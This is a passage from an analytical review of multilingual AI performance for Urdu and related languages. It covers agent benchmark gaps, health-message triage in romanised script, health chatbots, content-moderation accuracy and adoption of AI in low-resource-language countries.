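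|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 86% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 67% |

Gemini has the smallest gap in points, but Claude keeps a larger share of its English performance. Scores based on three attempts also understate the gap. With a single attempt, which is closer to how people use an agent, Claude's gap was 14.0 points.

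Flaws in the tests account for part of this gap. Caciolai and colleagues examined a sample of Claude's failures and attributed 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to faulty translation of the tasks and 10% to the program that marked the results. By that estimate, the model's weakness accounts for about 8 of the 14 points. The estimate doesn't apply to the 9.1 points in the table, where a task counts as failed only if all three attempts fail. Among tasks that Claude solved in English but never in the other language, faulty translation caused 59% of the failures and the model 33%. The gaps in the table may therefore overstate how much worse the agents are in other languages.

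The agents failed more often by taking too many or too few actions, or by writing a poor reply, than by getting a number or a name wrong, which was rare. In other languages, they spent more of their effort looking things up and less of it making changes. GPT-5.4 used its tools 22% more often in other languages than in English, and 41% more often in Hindi. This extra tool use raises the cost of working in a language that already needs more tokens. Among open-weight agents, up to 44% of Hindi runs exceeded a context window of about 131,000 tokens, and the team had to give an agent a larger window if it had failed for this reason alone.

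Larger models didn't remove the gap. In a separate experiment with four Qwen3.5 models, the difference between English and the other languages was 8.1 points for the weakest model, which uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, and 12.7 points for the largest. The published averages imply that the weakest model scored about 18% in English and 10% in the other languages, while the largest scored about 32% and 19%. Scores in the other languages were therefore about 55% of the English score for the weakest model and 60% for the largest, so the relative gap changed little.

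Hindi was among the weakest languages for every Qwen3.5 model. The largest completed 31.6% of the tasks in English and 9.2% in Hindi. Faulty translations probably account for some of that difference too, but Hindi is the closest language to Urdu in the study, and models have less text to learn from in Urdu than in Hindi.

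## How reliably do models sort urgent health messages in romanised text?

Organisations that answer health questions over WhatsApp have to find the urgent ones quickly, a task called triage. In *Script Gap*, Khullar and colleagues tested eight language models on triage, using real messages to a maternal health organisation in India. The models did worse when people typed in Latin letters. The strongest lost between 1 and 8 points of weighted F1, and the largest loss for any model in any language was 24 points. By contrast, models usually did slightly better with Latin letters on the tidy exam questions from Faheem and colleagues.

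### What people wrote and what the models had to decide

The 3,153 messages were in English, Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi, Nepali, Telugu and Kannada. About 56% were romanised, including 83% of those in Hindi and 73% of those in Telugu. A test in Devanagari alone would therefore represent only about one in six Hindi messages.

Each model had to choose one of three labels for every message. "Emergency" was for symptoms that might need urgent care, such as bleeding or a baby who has stopped feeding. "Non-emergency" was for routine questions, for example about diet. "Insufficient information" was for messages too vague to judge, such as "Main ek BP patient hoon" (I am a blood pressure patient), which mentions no current symptom. The models had instructions to prefer "emergency" when in doubt between that and "insufficient information".

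These are the weighted F1 scores of two of the models:

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |

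The loss from romanisation depends on the model as well as the language. In Kannada, GPT-4o lost 2.8 points and Qwen3-80B lost 22.3. Kannada spelling alone can't explain that difference, so Qwen3 was probably trained on much less romanised Kannada than GPT-4o.

Hindi had the smallest loss with both models. This is mildly encouraging for Roman Urdu, because casual Hindi and Urdu are very similar when written in Latin letters, but the study doesn't include Urdu. Newer models also outperform the ones it tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

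Models seem to sort romanised messages better when the messages include some English. In an earlier version of the study, five strong models averaged an F1 of 80.3 on romanised messages that mixed in another language, usually English, and 70.4 on those that didn't. Roman Urdu messages often contain English too, so the score on mixed messages may be the better guide to how well models would sort them.

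Different people wrote the native-script and romanised messages, so they may have asked different things. Some of the loss in the table could come from harder questions rather than the script.

### Which mistakes become more common

The clearest change is that models labelled 25.2% of non-emergencies "insufficient information" in Latin letters, compared with 12.8% in native script. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly described one of these messages, "Tika kb lgega isko" (when will this one get the vaccine), as a question about vaccination timing, but marked it "insufficient information" because it gave no symptoms. Senders wait longer if a service answers such messages with another question, and staff have more to read if it passes the messages to them.

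Calling an emergency a non-emergency is more dangerous, and this became less common, falling from 21.2% of emergencies in native script to 15.3% in Latin letters. But an emergency marked "insufficient information" doesn't get flagged either. The next table therefore gives the share of emergencies that each model correctly labelled as emergencies:

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, romanised | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, romanised |
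|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.4% | 70.1% | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| Punjabi | 80.0% | 67.2% | 81.1% | 67.2% |
| Telugu | 64.9% | 58.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Nepali | 74.5% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 70.7% |
| Marathi | 38.6% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 54.8% |
| Kannada | 50.0% | 61.2% | 66.2% | 62.7% |

The models flagged a smaller share of romanised emergencies than of native-script ones in nine of the 12 comparisons, though in Marathi both models did better with Latin letters. Some of these differences could easily be chance. The romanised Nepali percentages, for example, are consistent with only 41 emergencies, so a single message changes the result by more than two percentage points. In the earlier version of the study, missed emergencies rose slightly, from 6.5% in native script to 7.7% in Latin letters. The evidence on dangerous mistakes is therefore mixed, but both versions report that "insufficient information"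 becomes more common with romanised text.

Averaged across the six languages, GPT-4o flagged 64% of emergencies in native script and 63% in Latin letters. Missing more than a third of emergencies in either script is a much bigger problem than the one-point difference between them. Weighted F1 can fail to reflect how many emergencies a model misses. When Khullar and colleagues tried four prompts with GPT-4o on a sample of 500 messages, weighted F1 stayed between 0.756 and 0.767, while the share of emergencies flagged ranged from 48% to 61%.

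### Do models misread the messages or mislabel them?

The team took prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, and prepared each one in native script and in Latin letters so that the content was identical. Models scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanised versions.

To separate misreading from mislabelling, the team had a language model read the reasoning behind each answer and judge whether it captured the main medical meaning. They then compared scores only on prompts that had passed this check in both scripts:

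| Language | Prompts understood in both scripts | F1, native | F1, romanised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 364 | 76.5 | 74.5 | −2.0 |
| Punjabi | 324 | 72.3 | 73.1 | +0.8 |
| Marathi | 263 | 72.6 | 63.7 | −8.9 |
| Nepali | 257 | 75.7 | 71.0 | −4.7 |
| Telugu | 174 | 73.7 | 72.7 | −1.0 |
| Kannada | 145 | 79.1 | 67.9 | −11.2 |
| All six | 1,527 | 74.8 | 70.9 | −3.8 |

A loss of 3.8 points remained, which suggests that about 70% of the original 5.4-point loss came from wrong labels and the rest from misreading. This split is very rough because the two averages cover different sets of prompts.

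Hindi and Telugu both have small losses in this table, but far fewer prompts passed the check in Telugu (174) than in Hindi (364, close to the 397 in the English comparison). When the models understood romanised Telugu, they labelled it almost as well as native Telugu, so their main difficulty was probably reading it. But a prompt failed the check if the model misread either version, so some of the failed Telugu prompts may have been hard to read in native script too. In Kannada, the models seem to have had trouble with both reading and labelling.

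A model can interpret a message correctly and still give it the wrong label. In one Hindi example, the writer had stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The model's reasoning on the romanised version included all these details and the possibility that such symptoms could mean a serious complication. But the model labelled the message "conditionally emergent", which is for cases that might be urgent depending on further details, when the correct label was "emergent".

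People checked 20 of the judge's decisions in each language and agreed with 95% in Hindi, 80% in Telugu and 75% in Nepali. The Telugu result is therefore less certain than the Hindi one. The HealthBench prompts may also not resemble real messages, because a program romanised them.

A different experiment avoided this problem by starting from real romanised messages. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert them into native script or translate them into English, and then had two models label the results:

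| Text given to the model | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Romanised messages, unchanged | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| The same messages translated into English | 77.5 | 76.0 |
| The same messages converted into native script | 80.1 | 76.4 |
| Messages that people wrote in native script | 81.3 | 77.6 |

Conversion recovered 4.8 of the 6.0 points GPT-4o had lost and 3.4 of the 4.6 Llama 4 had lost. This is good evidence that most of the loss came from how the messages were written and not from harder questions. GPT-4o did the conversion itself, which also suggests that it could read most of the messages. However, conversion expands abbreviations such as "kb" for "kab" (when) as well as changing the script, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Latin letters from that of hurried spelling.

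The team also measured how uncertain two open-weight models were about each next token. Uncertainty was higher in romanised messages than in native script. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 5.6 and 3.6 bits. Like perplexity, this measure is an average per token, so it doesn't allow a fair comparison between scripts. Even English scored higher than native script, at 4.9 bits.

### How many extra errors could this cause?

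Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at the organisation, which reaches 41 million people. The calculation multiplies that number by the share of romanised messages and the average loss in F1:

41 million × 56% × 8.6% = 1.97 million

The most doubtful assumption is that everyone the organisation reaches sends exactly one message. There would be about 200,000 extra errors if only one person in ten sent one, and nearly 10 million if everyone sent five.

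The calculation also treats a loss in F1 as if it were a rise in the error rate, but this matters less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mislabelled 20.9% of native-script messages (221 of 1,057) and 28.9% of romanised ones (513 of 1,774), a difference of 8.0 points. For GPT-4o the difference was 6.7 points. Using these differences instead of 8.6 points gives between 1.5 and 1.8 million errors, and using the 5.4-point loss on matched HealthBench prompts would give about 1.2 million.

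These two models made about seven or eight more mistakes per 100 messages when the messages were romanised. The extra mistakes aren't necessarily harmful, since many are routine questions marked as too vague. Harm would also depend on whether staff checked the labels.

### Checking uncertain answers a second time

The study proposes a two-pass remedy. The model first labels every message using an ordinary prompt. Only if its answer is uncertain does the message go through a second prompt, designed to handle differences in script. About 24% of messages needed the second pass with GPT-4o and 16% with Qwen3-80B.

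The table gives simple averages for romanised messages in the six languages, calculated from the published results for each one:

| Model and method | Weighted F1 | Emergencies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 73.8 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o, script-aware prompt for every message | 76.7 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o, two passes | 81.4 | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-80B, ordinary prompt | 66.9 | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-80B, script-aware prompt for every message | 76.5 | 65.3% |
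| Qwen3-80B, two passes | 74.6 | 73.2% |

Using the script-aware prompt for every message raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 by almost three points but made the model miss many more emergencies, so it would have been a bad choice. The two-pass method improved both F1 and the detection of emergencies. With Qwen3, the script-aware prompt alone had the best F1, but the two-pass method flagged more emergencies, which is probably more important to a health service.

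Two passes also required fewer output tokens than using the longer method throughout. GPT-4o produced 249,000 instead of 329,000, and Qwen3 produced 319,000 instead of 668,000.

The method reduced the average difference in F1 between native and romanised messages from 5.8 points to 1.2 for GPT-4o, and from 12.1 to 6.9 for Qwen3. GPT-4o still failed to flag 31% of romanised emergencies, so a service using it would need another way to catch the ones it misses.

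Routing by uncertainty works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Romanised messages seem to increase uncertainty, at least as measured by disagreement between models. Five models all gave the same label to 60.4% of native-script messages but only 52.2% of romanised ones. Still, an emergency that a model confidently labels as non-urgent never reaches the second prompt.

### Health chatbots in use

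Researchers have tried health chatbots with Roman Urdu users in Pakistan, though not for sorting emergencies. *Development and feasibility testing of an artificially intelligent chatbot* (Siddiqi, Miraj and colleagues, 2024) describes Bablibot, which answered questions from parents in Karachi about childhood vaccination. It ran from March 2020 to April 2021, before ChatGPT, mostly by text message. The developers had only a helpline's call log to train it on, which wasn't enough, so they restricted it to certain topics and had people answer everything else.

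In total, 677 people used Bablibot in 874 conversations. It passed 63% of the conversations to a person at the first message. Of those it kept, it handled 43% correctly over the whole period and 61% in the last four months. This implies that it handled only about 16% of all conversations correctly by itself over the whole period (0.37 × 0.43).

Siddiqi and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 99.3%, but this appears to measure something much narrower than whether parents got a useful answer. In a voluntary survey with 307 responses, 90% were satisfied with the service, partly because people stepped in when the software failed. The study is good evidence that parents will ask health questions in Roman Urdu, but it provides only weak evidence of how well current models can handle them.

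*Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer chatbot that used GPT-4o to answer questions about menstrual health on WhatsApp. The team designed it with 30 college students in Lahore, all of whom avoided Urdu script in their everyday messages. GPT-4o often failed to keep to one language, so the team trained a small classifier to label each message as English or Urdu, which made the replies more consistent. They also gave the chatbot a set of answers from an experienced gynaecologist to draw on.

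Thirteen women used it for two weeks, producing 403 messages. The researchers and a doctor monitored the conversations and found no harmful or medically inaccurate answers. The sample is too small to rule out rare mistakes. Even if all 403 messages were independent answers, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%.

The gynaecologist's answers may have contributed to the finished chatbot's good record. In the design workshops, Shahnawaz and colleagues asked ordinary ChatGPT whether "filthy blood" stays inside the body, a common myth about menstruation. It once answered that the blood is usually clean, but another time it advised seeing a doctor if filthy blood remained. The finished chatbot also declined questions outside menstrual health, so we can't infer from that record how it would handle a message about heavy bleeding in pregnancy.

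An Indian project comes closer to triage. *MATRI* (2026) describes an assistant for an existing WhatsApp service in English, Hindi and Assamese, meant to answer routine pregnancy questions and recognise symptoms that need same-day care. The researchers tested it offline on 781 real questions that the service's scripted replies couldn't answer. An offline test can't show whether women would follow the advice or reach a clinic in time.

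Even perfect conversion into Urdu script would leave another difficulty, because patients often avoid medical terms or don't know them. Humayun, Zubair and Mustafa (2025), in *Between Myths and Metaphors*, collected such expressions at a charitable hospital in Lahore, where they observed 40 consultations and interviewed patients, doctors and nurses. These are some of the phrases:

| Roman Urdu | Literal meaning | What the patient may mean |
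|---|---|---|
| chhota operation | small operation | An episiotomy, a cut made during childbirth |
| tareekh nahi ayi | the date has not come | A late period or a pregnancy |
| gosht ka piece | piece of meat | A menstrual clot, miscarriage tissue or a polyp |
| rasoli | tumour | A fibroid, cyst, polyp or ectopic pregnancy |

They turned the expressions into 71 Roman Urdu prompts and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for the medical term and a suitable reply. The models struggled with myths, words with several meanings, and ordinary phrases that have a special meaning in a maternity ward. Spelling can also cause confusion. Humayun and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a model mixed up "rokna", used for contraception, and "rukna", used for miscarriage.

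Some of these phrases don't contain enough information for anyone to judge their urgency. An ectopic pregnancy can be life-threatening, while many fibroids need no treatment, yet a patient may call either one "rasoli". In the hospital, patients often pointed to where it hurt and let the doctor examine them, but a chatbot can only ask questions. "Insufficient information" may be the right label for a message like this, provided the chatbot immediately asks about pain or bleeding.

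## Is harmful content caught as well in Urdu as in English?

Nobody has properly measured whether harmful content is caught as well in Urdu as in English. A fair test would give a model the same posts in both languages and compare its labels with those of people who read each version. Each study so far lacks at least one part of this test, and their results don't all agree.

Moderation can fail Urdu speakers by leaving a threat or slur online, or by removing a legitimate post, such as a news report. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, because a system that flags anything doubtful catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts. We therefore learn little from the number of posts a system flags unless we also know how many should have been flagged.

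### Posts that models flag only in translation

The most direct comparison comes from Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*. They tested five models on six collections of social media posts: three in Urdu script, one in Roman Urdu, one in Roman Urdu mixed with English, and one in English. Each model labelled a post as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated it into English and labelled its own translation. The "missed-in-Urdu" rate is the share of posts that a model called normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English:

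| Model | Label changed | Flagged only in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

These figures cover about 4,500 posts per model and leave out the English collection. The two small open-weight models changed their labels much more often than the others. All five models are now old, so current ones may be more consistent.

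Few of the changed labels were cases of missed abuse. GPT-4o changed its label for 18.0% of the posts, but only 2.4% were posts that it passed in the original and flagged in English. The rest either switched between "hateful" and "offensive" or went from flagged in the original to normal in English. The paper gives no rate for this last group, but its diagram shows many such changes in the open-weight models. A platform using those models could miss some abuse in Urdu and still remove more Urdu posts than it would if the same posts were in English.

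The missed-in-Urdu rate also doesn't measure the share of abuse that a model misses, because it doesn't use human labels. Suppose 40 of 100 posts are abusive, and a model flags 20 of those 40 in both languages, 2 only in English and 18 in neither. Its missed-in-Urdu rate is 2%, but the model misses half of the abusive posts in Urdu.

The collections' human labels suggest a much bigger problem with either the models or the labels themselves. Annotators had marked 1,216 posts as hate that all five models classified as normal. If these posts all come from the five Urdu collections, they make up more than a quarter of the total. Kara-Isitt and colleagues mention one post that annotators had marked as hate although it defended a religious minority, but nobody has reviewed the rest. The team also converted one collection's emotion labels into abuse labels.

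### How much of the difference is due to Urdu?

Translation can make a post more or less offensive. An Urdu insult may sound mild in English, or a clumsy translation may turn a joke into a slur. To see whether the models' own translations had distorted the results, the team took 125 posts, had Google Translate and Meta's NLLB translate them as well, and gave the new versions to three of the models. This table shows how often the label differed from the one for the original post:

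| Model | Its own translation | Google Translate | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

The results with Google Translate were similar to the original ones, so the team concludes that self-translation didn't inflate the original results much. That seems right, but a lot of the instability seems to have little to do with Urdu. The models gave the Google and NLLB English translations of a post different labels 14% to 23% of the time, which is about as often as their labels changed between Urdu and English, or more often. NLLB's poorer translations probably explain part of this.

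The check is weaker evidence about missed abuse, because a single post changes the rate by 0.8 percentage points. GPT-4o's missed-in-Urdu rate was 2.4% with Google Translate and 5.6% with NLLB, a difference of only four posts.

The English collection, meant as a control, needed no translation, so each label was compared with itself and the result was bound to be 0%. A more useful control would reword the English posts, or translate them into French and back, and count how often the labels changed.

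The study can't isolate the effect of script either, because going from Urdu script to English also changes the language. It says its Roman Urdu collection, HS-RU-20, was transliterated from posts in Urdu script, but *Hate-Speech Detection in Roman-Urdu* (Khan, Shahzad and Malik, 2021) describes selecting tweets already written in Latin letters. The greater stability of labels in Latin letters was therefore measured on different posts, some of which were already partly in English.

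To isolate the effect of script, native speakers could write each post in both Urdu and Roman script, using the same words, and others could label every version. Researchers would then compare how much abuse a model misses and how many harmless posts it flags in each script. Professional English translations of the same posts would let them measure the effect of language separately.

### How well do models agree with human labels?

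Maab, Haider and Yamagishi (2026), in *Prompt-driven Detection of Offensive Urdu Language using Large Language Models*, did use human labels. They tested models on about 25,700 posts in three collections, two in Roman Urdu and one in Urdu script. These are the F1 scores for telling abusive posts from harmless ones, with English instructions and four solved examples. The last row is an older kind of classifier that learned from labelled posts:

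| Model | Roman Urdu tweets | Roman Urdu YouTube comments | Urdu-script posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.6 | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 85.8 | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.8 | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT+CNN, fine-tuned | 89.2 | 92.5 | 78.0 |

GPT-4 scored highest on one Roman Urdu collection and lowest on the other, so the choice of posts seems to matter more than the script. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models probably do better. There was no English collection, so we can't tell from these scores how far Urdu is behind English.

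Even systems with good scores could wrongly remove many posts. About half of the posts in each collection were abusive, far more than on ordinary social media. If 200 of 10,000 posts were abusive and a system correctly classified 89% of each kind, roughly GPT-4's accuracy in Urdu script, it would flag 178 abusive posts and 1,078 harmless ones. Only about one flagged post in seven would be abusive. HS-RU-20 has the same limitation, since Khan and colleagues searched under political hashtags that they expected to attract abuse, and most of the tweets they kept were hostile.

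Smaller models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B often labeled harmless posts as abusive. According to the error analysis, even a slightly derogatory element could cause this. Models also had trouble telling kinds of abuse apart, which matters if a platform has different rules for each kind. GPT-4's F1 fell to 77.6 when it had to sort tweets into five categories, including religious hate and sexual hate.

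The language of the instructions made a difference too. On the Roman Urdu tweets, GPT-4 scored 92.6 with English instructions, 89.1 with instructions in Urdu script and 85.4 with instructions in Roman Urdu. But some of the drop may come from the wording. Maab and colleagues couldn't find a clear Urdu term for "not abusive", so they used "ikhlaqi" (ethical) and "khair ikhlaqi" (unethical) as the labels, and a post can be unethical without being abusive.

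### Do moderation tools and researchers cover Urdu?

Kara-Isitt and colleagues left out the widely used Perspective API because it doesn't support Urdu. Perspective is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. Its website, in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, lists 18 supported languages, including Hindi and Hinglish. The tool may therefore handle some casual Roman Urdu, but it doesn't support Urdu script.

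Urdu won't get support now, because the service is about to close. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will run until December 31, 2026, and it stopped taking new requests after February. Jigsaw cites progress in AI as one reason and says there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Websites that relied on it will need a replacement, in many cases probably a general language model, so how well those models handle Urdu will matter more.

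Researchers have paid Urdu little attention at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, an important venue for work on harmful content. Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from its first nine editions, held from 2017 to 2025, and found none dedicated to Urdu or Bengali. Six to eight dealt with Hindi and five or six with German, which has far fewer speakers than Urdu.

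However, they overstate the gap when they conclude that the field has no Urdu benchmark for hate speech, since they used several labelled Urdu collections themselves. Maab and colleagues cite a 2021 competition on detecting abusive and threatening language in Urdu, run by the Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) describes a labelled collection in three languages, including 3,197 Urdu tweets. Its annotators agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 across the three languages). But Urdu lacks a shared test with matching posts in both scripts and in English.

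### Does safety training fail in Urdu?

Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026), in *Pak3H*, say that it does. They adapted three English tests, of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, for use in Pakistan. Six bilingual students sorted 17,846 items and rewrote those tied to Western life. For example, one answer about when children can stay home alone now cites Pakistan's penal code instead of the American Academy of Pediatrics. A program then translated everything into Urdu, and annotators corrected the translation. About 85% of the items needed no local changes, so Pak3H is mostly a carefully edited translation.

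For the harmlessness test, Hashmat and colleagues took 12,584 existing pairs of questions and answers from an English safety collection. They ran Beaver-Dam-7B, a classifier that had learned mainly from English, on the English and Urdu versions. It classed 74.1% of the answers as unsafe in English and 88.7% in Urdu. Because no chatbot wrote answers for the test, this result describes how the classifier labels Urdu and not how chatbots respond to people who write in it, although the team interprets it as a failure of the models' safeguards.

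The classifier probably flagged too much in Urdu. The students had adapted only about 16% of the pairs. If the classifier had flagged 74% of those in English, as it did overall, flagging all of them in Urdu would have added only about 4 of the 14.6 points, so most of the rise must have come from pairs that said the same thing in both languages. Poor Urdu seems to make the overflagging worse, because the share of flagged text rose to 93.1% with raw machine translation.

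Hashmat and colleagues reject this explanation because people agreed with the classifier on 88% of 300 sampled Urdu inputs and 92% of the matching English ones. That doesn't settle the matter, because they don't report whether the errors were false alarms or missed unsafe content. If the sample is typical and all the Urdu errors were false alarms, the true share of unsafe pairs in Urdu would be about 77%, close to the English figure. The result would then suggest a risk of wrongful removal rather than missed abuse.

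The other two tests did use models' answers. For helpfulness, GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with a reference answer and picked the better one. These are the shares of comparisons that two models won:

| Model and tasks | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, directly translated | 43.4% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, adapted to Pakistan | 36.2% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, directly translated | 35.2% | 30.1% |
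| DeepSeek-V3.2, adapted to Pakistan | 28.5% | 19.4% |

Both models' performance dropped more on the local tasks, which suggests that their answers about Pakistan are less well informed or less well written. But there were only 335 of these tasks, and GPT-4o-mini may itself judge less accurately in Urdu.

On the honesty test of 817 questions, the share of truthful answers for GPT-4o-mini fell from 88.3% in English to 74.1% in Urdu. The paper sometimes describes GPT-4o-mini as a model being tested and sometimes as a judge of other answers, so it's unclear how much of the drop is due to the judging. Some of the adapted questions are also faulty. One about an American musician born in New York became a question about the singer Nusrat Fateh Ali Khan that wrongly gives his birthplace as Lahore instead of Faisalabad.

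### Legitimate posts that Meta removed

The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes the best-documented wrongful removal in Urdu. The Board reviews moderation decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and funds the Board but doesn't run it. In January 2022, an Urdu newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for women and girls. A user started to report the post but never finished. The unfinished report triggered a classifier, which sent the post to an Urdu-speaking reviewer. The reviewer removed it as praise of a terrorist organisation.

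The newspaper appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer made the same mistake. The post then went into a queue for correcting errors, but nobody looked at it. In mid-2022, fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers worked on that queue, and they had other duties. Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the case. By then, the page's administrator had spent several days unable to use some of Facebook's features.

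Language software was only a small part of this failure. Both reviewers could read the post, and the Oversight Board mainly blamed Meta's rules, which banned "praise" of the Taliban but allowed news reports about it, without explaining the difference. Urdu speakers had an extra disadvantage because Meta changed the English version of the rule in December 2021 to say that it would remove unclear posts by default, but hadn't updated the Urdu version five months later.

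A rule about a single word probably affected many more people. Urdu borrowed "shaheed" from Arabic. It often means "martyr", but people also use it for soldiers who died for their country or for victims of a disaster, and some families use it as a name. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, even in a news report. In *Referring to designated dangerous individuals as "Shaheed"*, the Oversight Board reports that Meta believed the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta also acknowledged that it might be removing a significant amount of speech not meant as praise.

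Meta announced in July 2024 that it would end the blanket ban, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *Meta ends ban on word 'shaheed'*. The Board found that the ban had most affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that had borrowed the word, but gave no figures for Urdu.

Other removals have nothing to do with language. In *News Documentary on Child Abuse in Pakistan*, the Board had to decide whether the news value of a Voice of America Urdu documentary justified identifying child victims, and it restored the documentary.

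These cases don't show how often Meta wrongly removes Urdu posts. In the Taliban case, the Board asked Meta how accurately it enforced its ban on praise and how many removals it reversed on appeal, and got only partial answers. The Board has since recommended that Meta publish the accuracy of its classifiers for this policy in a form that allows comparison between languages. If those figures covered both missed violations and wrongful removals, they would be better evidence for Urdu than any of the tests above, at least for this policy on Meta's platforms.

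## Do people use AI less where it handles their language badly?

People in countries whose main languages have little text use AI less than half as much as people elsewhere. But most of these countries also have lower incomes and less internet access, which would reduce AI use in any language. The gap is much smaller after adjusting for these differences, and it is still unclear how much of what remains is due to poor language support.

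### What the World Bank measured

The World Bank's short article *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares the number of people who speak each language with the number of web addresses in it. English has nearly half of all addresses, while languages of low- and middle-income countries have few, even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. The comparison measures how much text AI models have to learn from, and doesn't test the models themselves. The amount of text is still a reasonable guide to how well models work, with exceptions such as Maltese.

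The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, from the same month, puts English at 42.6% of addresses, followed by Russian at 6.2% and German at 5.8%. It also cites tests in which models were about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. That gap is an average across several models and would greatly overstate the problem for Urdu, because the best models already answer most school exam questions in Urdu correctly.

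In another of its examples, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65% when researchers replaced one key word in a formal Arabic sentence with the everyday Egyptian word. This example is closer to the situation of Roman Urdu because many people write in Egyptian Arabic too, but models learn mostly from formal text.

The World Bank also asked governments what limits their use of AI in public services. Over 75% of the low- and lower-middle-income countries that replied named weak AI support for local languages as an important barrier. Only 24 such countries took part, and officials' opinions aren't evidence of what the public does. In a separate survey of firms in six developing countries, including 1,355 firms in India, the main reasons for not using AI were lack of knowledge and high cost. Language wasn't among the reasons in the published results, so they can't show how much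 it mattered.

In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, according to Mahler, Wang and Weber's *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They visited it eight times as often as users in lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Pakistan. These figures count only people who are already online, so lack of internet access can't fully explain the gap. Language could be part of the explanation, but so could cost and skills. In low-income countries, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15% of an average person's budget, and fewer than 5% of people had basic digital skills in 2023.

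### How much of the gap is due to language?

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), Misra, Zamir and colleagues, all at Microsoft, tried to separate the effect of language from these other causes. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups, mainly by how much web text each one has, and assigned each country to the group of its dominant language. They then compared these groups using Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and economies.

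In 2025 that share was 9.9% in the low-resource countries and 21.3% in the others, a difference of 11.4 points. The team then adjusted for income per person, access to electricity, internet access and the age of the population. They did this in four ways, three of which gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones:

| Method | Estimated gap, in points | 95% confidence interval |
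|---|---|---|
| Main model: weighting and a regression for percentages | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with a separate prediction of AI use | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression, no weighting | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

In the main estimate, less than a fifth of the original difference remained. The claim that AI use is about 20% lower because of language comes from this estimate. The model predicts that use in these countries would rise from 10.0% to 12.1% if their languages were better resourced, an increase of 21% (confidence interval 4% to 38%).

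The four estimates are similar, but two of the intervals barely include zero. All four methods also used the same countries and background data, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. After weighting, the comparison group was only about as informative as 21 equally weighted countries.

### Is language really the cause?

Microsoft's later description of language inclusion as an "independent and powerful driver" of AI use is stronger than the study supports, because the study left out other factors that could explain the remaining gap, most obviously schooling. If people in the low-resource countries had two years less schooling than people in comparison countries with similar incomes, and each year of schooling raised AI use by half a point, schooling would account for one point, about half of the estimated language effect. These numbers are invented, but a difference of that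 size is plausible.

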